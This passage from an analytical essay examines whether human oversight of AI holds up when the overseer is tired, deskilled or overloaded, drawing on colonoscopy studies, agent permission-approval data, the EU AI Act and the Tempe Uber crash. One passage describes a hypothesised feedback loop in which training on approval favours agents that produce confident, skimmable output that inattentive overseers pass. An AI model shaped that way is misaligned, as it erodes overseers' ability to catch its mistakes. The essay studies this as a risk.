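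Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years. The analysis included 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 for each endoscopist, although their real exposure was probably greater because the analysis excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues also describe an effect on "behaviour". The remedy depends on the explanation, since a careless search might improve within a day of someone mentioning it, while a lost skill needs practice.

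The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. The endoscopists may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but advanced ones were so rare that the study could easily have failed to detect a change.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies.)

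| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly from before they had used it. For the experienced group, who most resemble the Polish endoscopists, the odds afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is therefore still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely in Norway.

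The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline confined to those polyps. The inexperienced endoscopists were also still learning during the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and their progress could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, which is also one of the Polish study's main weaknesses.

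AI might even build skill in beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies than trainees who learned without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for much of the difference.

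The case for using the software is also strong. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, although Pedersen and colleagues note that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. If the AI is always on and raises detection by 8 points, a hospital may reasonably accept that its endoscopists would do 6 points worse without it.

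An overseer is in a different position, because her job is to catch the AI's mistakes. She needs her own unaided judgement to do that, and the Polish study suggests this judgement may decline. Neither study directly measured how often endoscopists noticed a growth that the software had missed. They counted what endoscopists found with the software off.

### Approving an agent's every step

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and often stops to ask its user for permission. The user therefore has to oversee the agent while relying on it for her own work. After enough requests, people may stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

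Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve them without checking. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent, although part of the gap between commands and plans must arise because people can dislike a plan for many reasons besides danger. Anthropic does not report how long users spent reviewing requests, which would help show whether they had read them.

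In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do programming work with an AI agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

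These figures need some caution. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late in a session come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the figures can't show whether they missed the danger or had become reluctant to interrupt.

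The overall rate is still so low that these objections are unlikely to explain it. The fall over a session is harder to interpret. The testers might have been getting tired, in which case a break would help. Or they might have come to expect, after 50 harmless requests, that the next would be harmless too, and a break wouldn't change that.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI wears away the abilities needed to supervise it. They argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents harms human oversight.

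The slogan is broader than their evidence supports. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. They also quote developers who find reviewing an agent's work stultifying. The most relevant study they cite, which Passi co-wrote, found that experienced developers overseeing programming agents took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it had passed automated tests.

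Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI rather than people who oversee it. The essay writers weren't checking anyone's work, and the brain measurements don't show how many errors they would have missed. The developers did oversee agents, but their shortcuts don't show that they got worse at it, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that shortcuts are practical. To confirm that working with AI weakens overseers, researchers would need to test the same overseers before and after months of the work, and compare them with people who spent those months doing the task themselves.

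Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval, and an inattentive overseer tends to approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. The next overseer will then find it harder to spot a mistake. The reasoning is sound, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

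They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points explain why adapting would be difficult, but they don't show that people are failing to adapt. Users who reject 39% of plans seem to have worked out roughly what deserves their attention.

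Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and fuller logs would help, but these would not fully solve the problem. The overseer has to read explanations critically too, so they are least useful to someone who has stopped reading critically. A persuasive explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer more.

How an organisation arranges the work probably has a large effect on the overseer. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which groups of three had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants checked every test in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what kinds of mistake the AI made and look for those, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded participants' impressions,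 not their accuracy, but they suggest that checking everything is a particularly discouraging way to oversee a system. Well-designed automation can also make work easier. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study from 1979 in which workers whose process was easy to control, by hand or through adequate automation, had less stress, lower workloads and better health.

### What rest can repair

A half-hour break will probably improve the dispatcher's attention. She will know less about the queue when she returns, but she can catch up. The break won't change her trust in the software, which she has built up over three years of mostly correct rankings. For that to change, she would need to see the software make mistakes and find out about the ones she missed.

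A break cannot restore a lost skill either, because that takes practice. Bainbridge suggested letting people control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a hospital or a dispatch centre, this can put people at risk. If AI does raise adenoma detection by 8 points, the patients an endoscopist examines without it face a greater chance of a missed growth. A simulator avoids that risk, and Bainbridge recommended one where practice on the real process was not possible. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

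## Can oversight be claimed when the overseer is degraded?

Suppose the man with the aching jaw dies before an ambulance reaches him. The dispatch centre will probably tell his family, an inspector or a court that a human was overseeing the software. That statement can mean three things, and the dispatcher's exhaustion affects each differently.

### Three claims about oversight

A provider makes a design claim when it says that people can effectively oversee its system, which is the subject of Article 14. A deployer makes a staffing claim when it says that it gave the job to a suitable person and supported her, as Article 26 requires. Either may also make an output claim, that somebody meaningfully oversaw a particular output, such as the ranking that put the man ninth. These names are analytical, and the AI Act does not require anyone to show that a person considered every ranking. But his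 family will care most about the output claim, and how data protection law applies may also depend on it.

Each claim can be true while another is false. The provider might sell software that makes doubtful rankings easy to spot, but the staffing claim fails if the centre has an untrained temporary worker use it. Or the screen might hide the doubtful calls, and an unusually sharp dispatcher might find the man anyway and move him up. The dispatcher would have overseen that ranking despite the bad design. Even if the provider and the centre both do their jobs well, a rested, trained dispatcher may be thinking about something else when the call appears.

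For this reason, a document that supports one claim is often weak evidence for the others. Readers can't tell from the provider's test results who was on duty, or from a roster whether the person on duty read the list. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who comes across the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether any work demonstrates it.

The design claim can be false even when the overseer is fit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. If these findings are right, being well rested would not help the person overseeing such a system.

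### Two readings of Article 14

How much a degraded overseer weakens the design claim depends on how one reads Article 14. Under what could be called the capability reading, the article concerns only the product. The system must be one that people "can" oversee, and the provider must supply it so that they are "enabled" to do certain things. Bauer (2026) gives this reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stating that Article 14 does not require a human to be present, only that a human be able to override the system.

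There are good reasons for this reading, under which one person's tiredness is not evidence of whether the provider complied. A provider has to show that its system complies before selling it, when nobody knows who will be on duty on a given night. It would be strange if the same software complied at nine in the evening but not at four in the morning because a dispatcher in another city had slept badly. The Act also has a separate article for deployers, so a narrow reading of Article 14 need not leave the dispatcher's condition unregulated.

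The performance reading gives more weight to "effectively" and to the aim in Article 14(2) of preventing or minimising risks. Oversight that would work only with an ideal overseer does little to protect the people at risk. A provider that sells software for night work knows that tired people will supervise it, so it should design for them. The strongest form of this reading would hold the provider responsible for every lapse. That goes beyond the text, because Article 14(2) sets an aim and does not guarantee a result. The defensible form requires the provider to design only for predictable degradation.

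Several legal and official sources lean towards this milder version, but none settles it. Laux and Ruschemeier insist that a provider's measures must actually work, but they are discussing awareness of automation bias, not fatigue. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a 2026 commentary on Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who organises the article's requirements around the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work. A night shift is plainly part of that environment. An EDPS checklist (2026) makes effectiveness depend on how an organisation designs and carries out oversight, and calls for "fail-safe" processes where the risk to people's rights is high, but it concerns automated decisions in general and doesn't interpret Article 14.

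The readings are closer than they look, because the capability reading has to specify whose capability counts. If the overseer could be anyone imaginable, a stop button would be enough. But the European Commission's text of Article 14(4) refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and in a dispatch centre these are people who work nights. Article 14 is probably best read as setting a capability standard, measured by the people who will foreseeably do the work, in the conditions for which the provider sells the system. On that reading, one exhausted dispatcher would not put the provider in breach, but the provider might be in breach if it marketed software for use around the clock that exhausted dispatchers routinely cannot supervise.

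Neither reading confines oversight to the provider. Constantino notes in *Accountable AI* that some scholars and practitioners may take Article 14 to apply only to developers, but argues that accountability also requires looking at deployers' obligations. Otherwise, a deployer might answer every complaint about its night shift by pointing to the software's design.

### Four cases

**Sudden illness.** The dispatcher collapses with appendicitis at two in the morning. Nobody could have predicted it that night, and on the capability reading it has no bearing on the design. The performance reading is more demanding, because an event that one centre cannot foresee can be routine for a provider that supplies many. Suppose a dispatcher has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming incapacitated during a night shift. A centre with one dispatcher on duty each night would have about a 17% chance of at least one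 such event in a year. A provider supplying a hundred of these centres should expect about 18 a year.

The centre's staffing claim holds if somebody could have taken over within a reasonable time. It is weaker if the dispatcher was alone in the building and nobody would have found her before six. Either way, nobody oversaw the rankings the software produced while she lay on the floor.

The centre can foresee night-shift fatigue because it writes the roster. If it rosters one person alone for ten hours with no relief, knowing that night staff have missed dangerous rankings before, its claim to have given her the necessary support looks weak. The provider is still protected on the capability reading, but on the performance reading it needs to have considered night work when it designed and tested the system.

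The output claim is harder to judge. The Berlin students checked their aid more carefully when tired, and the military sonar searchers found about as many targets when tired as when alert. So neither the dispatcher's fatigue nor her presence is enough to show whether she oversaw a ranking, and someone would need evidence about that call to decide.

Suppose the software raises 240 alerts an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check. One person can check at most 180 an hour, so at least 60 go unchecked even if she is fully rested. If ordinary use produces this many alerts for a single overseer, the design claim fails on both readings, because no one could check them all.

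The result changes if the centre caused the overload. It might have connected three regions to one desk against the provider's instructions, or lowered the alert threshold after a scandal. The software may then be fine and the staffing claim false. Often the centre and the provider will share the fault, since a centre whose staff have been overloaded with alerts for months has had time to act. The EDPS gives the example of a controller who misses a critical alert, and recommends asking why the system allowed an unmanaged alert burden instead of why the controller didn't stop the failure. The output claim can still hold for the 180 alerts she examined, but not for the other 60.

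**Concealed intoxication.** Suppose a dispatcher drinks vodka from a water bottle and hides it well. A provider can foresee that some workers drink, and using the software while drunk might count as foreseeable misuse. But Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate measures, and a ranking program can do little about concealed drinking. The provider can probably still claim oversight on both readings, unless the design would also have failed with an overseer who was merely distracted.

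The staffing claim depends on what the centre knew or should have known. It holds if the centre had sensible rules on alcohol and no reason to suspect she had been drinking. It fails once a supervisor smells alcohol on her and leaves her at the desk. As for the output claim, a drunk person can still get an easy call right, but no centre could rely on her judgement, because alcohol can undermine the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

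The table applies this analysis to the four cases. No court or regulator has confirmed it.

| Case | Design claim, capability reading | Design claim, performance reading | Staffing claim | Output claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden illness | Survives | Survives if the design allows for a missing overseer | Survives if someone could take over | Fails while nobody is watching |
| Night-shift fatigue | Survives | Fails if the provider ignored night work | Fails if the centre ignored a known problem | Uncertain without evidence about the call |
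| Too many alerts | Fails if normal use produces them | Fails if normal use produces them | Fails if the centre caused or tolerated the overload | Fails for alerts nobody examined |
| Concealed intoxication | Survives | Probably survives | Survives until the centre has reason to suspect | Doubtful at best |

### Laws that mention the person's condition

Other EU laws are much more explicit than the AI Act about the state a person must be in. The closest comparison is EU drone law, which counts someone as a remote pilot even when the drone flies itself, provided they monitor its course and can intervene at any time. A remote pilot can therefore be a human on the loop. Regulation 2019/947 forbids remote pilots from performing their duties under the influence of alcohol or psychoactive substances, or when they are unfit because of injury, fatigue, medication, sickness or other causes. This duty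 falls on the pilot personally, whereas the AI Act puts its oversight duties on providers and deployers, so a drunk dispatcher breaks no rule in it.

Airline crews have a similar personal duty. Under Regulation 965/2012, the airline must also plan duty periods so that crew members stay sufficiently free from fatigue to operate safely. For a crew adjusted to local time and flying one or two sectors, the basic daily limit is 13 hours if they report in the morning but 11 if they report between 5 p.m. and 5 a.m.

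The dispatcher, in her tenth hour at just past four, would still be within that limit. But staying within the limit is not enough in aviation, where a pilot who feels unfit in the sixth hour must not fly, even if the timetable is legal. Using both an hours limit for employers and a duty on individuals deals with fatigue much better than either would alone, because people are poor judges of their own tiredness and hours worked are only a rough guide to it.

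Product law takes another approach, closer to Article 14, by requiring manufacturers to consider the user. Under Annex I of Regulation 2017/745, on medical devices, manufacturers reducing the risk of use errors must consider the user's knowledge, experience, education, training and surroundings and, where applicable, the "medical and physical conditions of intended users". That most obviously means lasting conditions, such as a tremor in a patient who has to inject himself. The wording is broad enough to include a nurse's exhaustion at the end of a shift, though whether it does is open to argument.

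Regulation 2023/1230, on machinery, is due to apply from January 2027 and mentions fatigue directly. Manufacturers must eliminate the discomfort, fatigue and stress that a machine causes its user, or reduce them as far as possible, taking account of ergonomic principles. One of these principles is to avoid monitoring that requires prolonged concentration, yet on-the-loop oversight usually involves prolonged monitoring. A machine builder should try to design out such monitoring, whereas a provider of dispatch software can meet the wording of Article 14 by enabling someone to "duly monitor" the system all night.

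The machinery rule concerns fatigue that the machine causes, so it would apply to a screen that wears people out but not to a dispatcher who arrives exhausted because of her newborn. The drone rule covers both kinds of fatigue but doesn't require the drone's manufacturer to address either.

### What the AI Act's silence means

A provider could argue that the AI Act leaves out the overseer's condition on purpose. Article 9 contains a list that closely resembles one in the medical device rules but omits "medical and physical conditions". Article 14 names one human weakness, automation bias, and lawyers often infer from the mention of one thing that the legislator meant to exclude others. The legislators must also have known about fatigue, since Recital 18 mentions systems that detect it in professional pilots and drivers.

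Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may name only automation bias because it reflects a choice to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions to the machine. On that view, Article 14 would be concerned with a tired dispatcher who goes along with the software's mistake, but not with one who makes her own. This distinction would be odd, since the caller is equally badly off in both cases, and it fits poorly with Article 14(2), which is about risks to people, not who made the decision.

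The stronger argument overall is that the Act does not exclude the overseer's condition. No provision states that this condition is irrelevant. The Act covers software as different as job-application sorting and emergency-call ranking, and a table of hour limits like the one for pilots would make no sense for most of it. Article 9 covers all known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider can mitigate, without listing them, so the absence of the word "fatigue" is weak evidence of exclusion. EU courts also consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording.

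Neither experiment on tired people with an automated aid found that they relied on it more, which weakens the alternative argument that fatigue matters because it increases automation bias.

So the law's silence probably leaves the matter to risk management, a real but vague duty that sets no maximum shift or alcohol limit and does not ban overseeing a system while ill. Other laws fill some of the gap. EU working-time law limits night workers' normal hours to an average of eight in 24, but countries may make exceptions for services such as ambulances if workers get compensating rest. A ten-hour night at the dispatch centre may therefore be lawful, but that would not show that the dispatcher could still oversee the software by the end of it.

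The result can also look arbitrary. If the same ranking program were a medical device for triaging hospital patients, the device rules would require the manufacturer to consider the user's physical condition. When the program ranks calls to 112, the manufacturer can argue that it has no such duty.

### If everyone is degraded, or a tired overseer is better than none

An overseer is degraded only if she falls short of what the task requires. Being somewhat tired, worried or out of practice, as everybody is, does not by itself disqualify her. But someone has to decide in advance how well an overseer must be able to perform the task.

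The imaginary dispatcher from earlier missed 4 of 20 misplaced calls when rested and 10 when tired. If the provider's tests and instructions assumed that an overseer would miss no more than 6, she meets that standard only when rested. If nobody set a figure, neither the centre nor its critics can say whether she was fit for the task. Article 9 requires thresholds for testing but does not mention one for the overseer. The objection also has some force against the output claim. Since the dispatcher misses a fifth of the errors even when rested, "a human oversaw this ranking" cannot honestly mean that she would certainly have corrected any error in it.

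The other objection is that a tired overseer may be better than none, and she may well be. The tired dispatcher still corrects 10 misplaced calls that unattended software would leave uncorrected, but she also makes 49 needless changes. Keeping her is therefore worthwhile only if each correction does more good than about five needless changes do harm, compared with about three for the rested dispatcher. This is probably true in emergency dispatch, where one correction may save someone from dying of a heart attack. It might not be true of recruitment software, because each needless change could deprive a good candidate of an interview.

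But having no overseer is rarely the only alternative. The centre could call in someone to relieve her, shorten the shift or fall back on a simpler way of ranking calls. Being better than nothing is a reason to keep her at the desk, but it doesn't justify telling the public that oversight was effective.

The overseer's presence can also weaken other safeguards. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that oversight induces unwarranted trust in AI. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, the providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge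 the system. If a company tests its software less thoroughly because a person will be watching, patients may be worse off with an exhausted overseer than with a well-tested system and no overseer.

### Who bears the consequences

When oversight fails, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone absorbs blame and protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in Elish's words as quoted by the EDPS.

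Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses the term "liability sponge" for the same idea and applies it to the crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Htin attributes her distraction to the brain's tendency to disengage from passive monitoring, which explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show. Still, only she was criminally charged, although investigators had also criticised Uber's system.

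A degraded overseer is especially easy to use as a crumple zone, because her condition offers a simple explanation for the failure. The dispatcher's exhaustion may be only the last of several causes of the man's death, but it is easily taken for the only one. The EDPS wants such incidents to trigger a root-cause analysis that covers the oversight tools, the alert thresholds and how communication works under stress.

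Fink's analysis helps identify when this blame is unfair. According to Leiden University, she describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or the time to influence them, which sets them up to fail. She distinguishes between output, process and accountability roles. A person in an output role checks whether the system is right, which people do rather badly, while one in a process role might give an affected person a hearing. Fatigue harms the output role most. A tired official may still listen patiently to someone appealing against a benefits decision, even if she could no longer find the error in the calculation. If someone has only the accountability role, her fitness to oversee the system hardly matters to the organisation, because her job is to take the blame.

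Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches its duties or a deployer that breaches Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Laux and Ruschemeier trace how a failure to enable awareness of automation bias could lead to such a fine, and other breaches of Article 14 could do so in the same way. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the company did to reduce the harm. An employee assigned to oversee a system has no duties under these provisions, so she cannot be fined under the Act, though she might be under employment or criminal law.

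The dispatch centre may escape a fine too, because each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Falsely claiming oversight can also lead to a separate fine. Article 99 sets a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A company would risk this fine if it assured an inspector that its staff review every output when it knew that nobody does so after midnight.

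Fines do not compensate the man's family, but the family might sue the provider under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by a defect. Article 13 is one of the few rules that work directly against the moral crumple zone, because under it the manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the ranking software was defective, the provider could not reduce what it owes the family by blaming the exhausted dispatcher.

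The family would still have to show a defect, and the two readings of Article 14 affect how easily they could do so. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. If Article 14 counts as such a requirement, and if it obliges providers to design for tired overseers, a provider that ignored them would face this presumption. On the capability reading, the presumption would not help the family. Htin describes another presumption in the directive, for cases where technical complexity makes the link between the product and the harm too difficult to prove. It is narrower than Htin's account suggests, because the claimant must also show that the defect or the link is likely.

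The directive does not cover a job applicant whom a tired recruiter wrongly rejected, because the applicant has suffered none of the kinds of damage it lists. It also doesn't normally cover a claim against the centre, which used the software but didn't make it. The family would need to bring that claim under national law on negligence or the liability of public bodies. The EU planned to make such claims easier through an AI Liability Directive, but the Commission dropped it in February 2025. Wilson and colleagues report a criticism that the draft excluded systems in which a person played a part, which gave companies another reason to claim they had a human in the loop.

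Htin discusses negligence through a formula from American law, named after Judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a second dispatcher costs €500 a night and would prevent one fatal delay every 200 nights, which a court values at €300,000. The expected saving is €1,500 a night, so the centre was negligent not to hire one. If the dispatcher would prevent one only every 1,000 nights, the saving falls to €300 and the centre was not negligent. European courts do not apply this formula as such, but many weigh similar factors. The result depends heavily on how many more errors staff miss when they are tired, which hardly any centre knows.

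Htin also cites the principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This gives sensible answers in the four cases. The provider can usually reduce a flood of alerts more cheaply than anyone else, the centre can change a roster that exhausts its dispatchers, and a dispatcher who hides her drinking could have stayed at home. Nobody is to blame for sudden illness, but arranging relief cover is probably the centre's cheapest remedy. The principle rarely makes the exhausted dispatcher liable, because she cannot stay alert by choice, while her employer can send a second person.

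Until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, Bauer expects contracts to determine whether a human fallback is real. Bauer proposes that the provider promise to pay if oversight fails, because a client can see that someone was trained but not whether that person can catch errors. Bauer is right about training but goes too far in claiming that such a promise is the provider's only way to prove the ability to catch errors, since a client can also test people with known errors. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the subject.

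No court or regulator is known to have decided whether oversight under the AI Act counts when the overseer is exhausted, overloaded or drunk. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet, so no authority could have fined anyone for breaching them. The nearest decisions come from data protection law. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the human review behind Uber's automated dismissal of several drivers as little more than symbolic. The case concerned what the reviewers did, and nobody had raised the question of their fitness to do it.

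## What must a system do when its overseer may be unfit?

A claim of oversight is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on one person staying fit all night. The provider can design the ranking software, and the centre can staff the desk, so that when the dispatcher may be unfit, someone else takes over in time or the software switches to a safe fallback. The AI Act contains no procedure for this, so the six conditions in the table draw on a mix of law, evidence and proposals.

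| Condition | Basis in the AI Act | Evidence | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits on workload and shift length | No figures, but deployers must follow the provider's instructions | People miss more on long watches, by amounts that vary with the task | Providers find a limit by testing and state it |
| Enough time to act | Arguably implied by "effectively" | People can need minutes to understand a crisis | Providers calculate the time for each kind of error |
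| Readiness check | None stated | People judge their own tiredness poorly | Check before and during the watch |
| Transfer to a second fit person | Two people required only for remote biometric identification, though "support" may include relief | One person can collapse or stop paying attention | Name the second person in advance |
| Safe state if nobody responds | Overseers must be able to stop the system safely | Some cars already stop by themselves | The system enters the safe state without a command |
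| Conditions for resuming | None stated | Little beyond the rules for cars | A fit person restarts the system deliberately |

### Enough time to act

An overseer can prevent a harm only if her correction takes effect before the harm occurs:

detection + understanding + decision + action < time until harm

Both sides start when the error occurs. Detection lasts until the overseer notices that something may be wrong. She then has to understand what it is and decide what to do. Action lasts until her response takes effect, so it includes the time a car needs to brake or an ambulance to arrive.

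Suppose the man with the aching jaw needs a crew within 20 minutes of his call, and the nearest crew is 9 minutes away. The dispatcher needs a minute to read the notes on his call, half a minute to decide and a few seconds to move him up. That leaves her about nine minutes to notice that his ranking is wrong. If she rereads the whole list every five minutes, she has time. But if she is exhausted, she may reread it just as often and see nothing wrong, in which case more time would not help. Oversight has to meet the time condition, but meeting it does not show that the oversight works.

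Designers should apply the condition to a slow overseer, not an average one. The tired students in Berlin took about 16% longer over each diagnosis at night, so a design that allowed only 10% more time than they needed by day would have failed at night. When the overseer has to work out a failure for herself, it is safer to assume the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park mention than a reaction time of a second or two.

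If the overseer has too little time to act, the provider can help them act faster by flagging doubtful outputs and showing the relevant facts beside them. It can also delay the harm, for example by having a lender's software hold a refusal until the morning or having a car slow down. Where neither is possible, a person cannot be the safeguard against that error, so the protection has to be automatic. The EDPS recommends guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it is ill-equipped to handle. It warns against assuming that a system will hand over control by itself in such conditions, because many systems cannot reliably detect when they have reached their limits.

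### The time available in Tempe

The safety driver in Tempe would have had almost no time to react if she had waited for the car to warn her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Radar first detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using the record of her earlier movements, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

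The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert her until that second had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

A driver who was watching the road would not have needed the alert. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 108 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 22 metres, leaving the driver around four seconds to notice the pedestrian, understand the danger and decide to brake. A person may not see someone at night as early as radar detects them, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

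Uber used the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That concern is legitimate, but Uber dealt with it by relying on the driver and did not do enough to keep the driver attentive. If the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, it made both Volvo systems available during automated driving and let its own software brake hard to reduce an impact.

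The investigators ruled out fatigue and intoxication. The crash happened about 45 minutes into the driver's shift, according to the trade newspaper Transport Topics, so neither a limit on hours nor a breath test would have prevented it. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A camera inside the car filmed her looking down, and the footage helped the investigators, but the car did not slow down in response. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and listed Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" among the contributing factors.

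Uber had also moved from two people in each test car to one. The remaining driver had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet mounted in the car. A second person could have taken over the reporting and might have noticed the phone and seen that the driver had stopped watching, although this isn't guaranteed, since each person may assume that the other is watching.

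The board's recommendations addressed this weakness. According to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*, the board wanted federal regulators to make sure companies monitor whether their safety drivers are paying attention. It also wanted states to require a plan for managing inattention before allowing tests on public roads.

### Limits on workload and shifts

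The dispatch centre can work out whether it has enough overseers before anyone gets tired. Suppose the ranking software flags 60 doubtful calls an hour and each takes 2 minutes to check, which makes 120 minutes of work an hour. Two overseers have 120 minutes an hour between them, so they have no time left for a difficult case or a break. Three have 180 minutes and are busy 67% of the time.

Even with three overseers, some alerts have to wait, because calls come in bunches. The standard formula for such queues, Erlang C, assumes that alerts arrive at random and that the time needed to check them varies widely. It gives these results:

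| Overseers and checking time | Share of time busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 overseers, 2 minutes | 100% | Nearly all, in a queue that keeps growing | No stable figure |
| 3 overseers, 2 minutes | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds |
| 4 overseers, 2 minutes | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds |
| 3 overseers, 16% slower | 77% | 60% | About 2 minutes |

The last row applies the Berlin students' 16% slowdown in checking to the dispatch centre, where the true figure may differ. That slowdown more than doubles the average wait. This matters for the time condition because an error goes undetected until someone opens the alert. If a centre plans for rested staff, its alerts may therefore wait far too long at four in the morning, even though everyone is still working carefully.

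Breaks also have to come out of this slack. When one of three overseers takes one, the other two have no slack left, so a centre that wants three people at the desk throughout the night needs a fourth. Filling one more post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. The provider may be able to help more cheaply. If it could cut the alerts to 40 an hour without losing the useful ones, two overseers would be busy 67% of the time.

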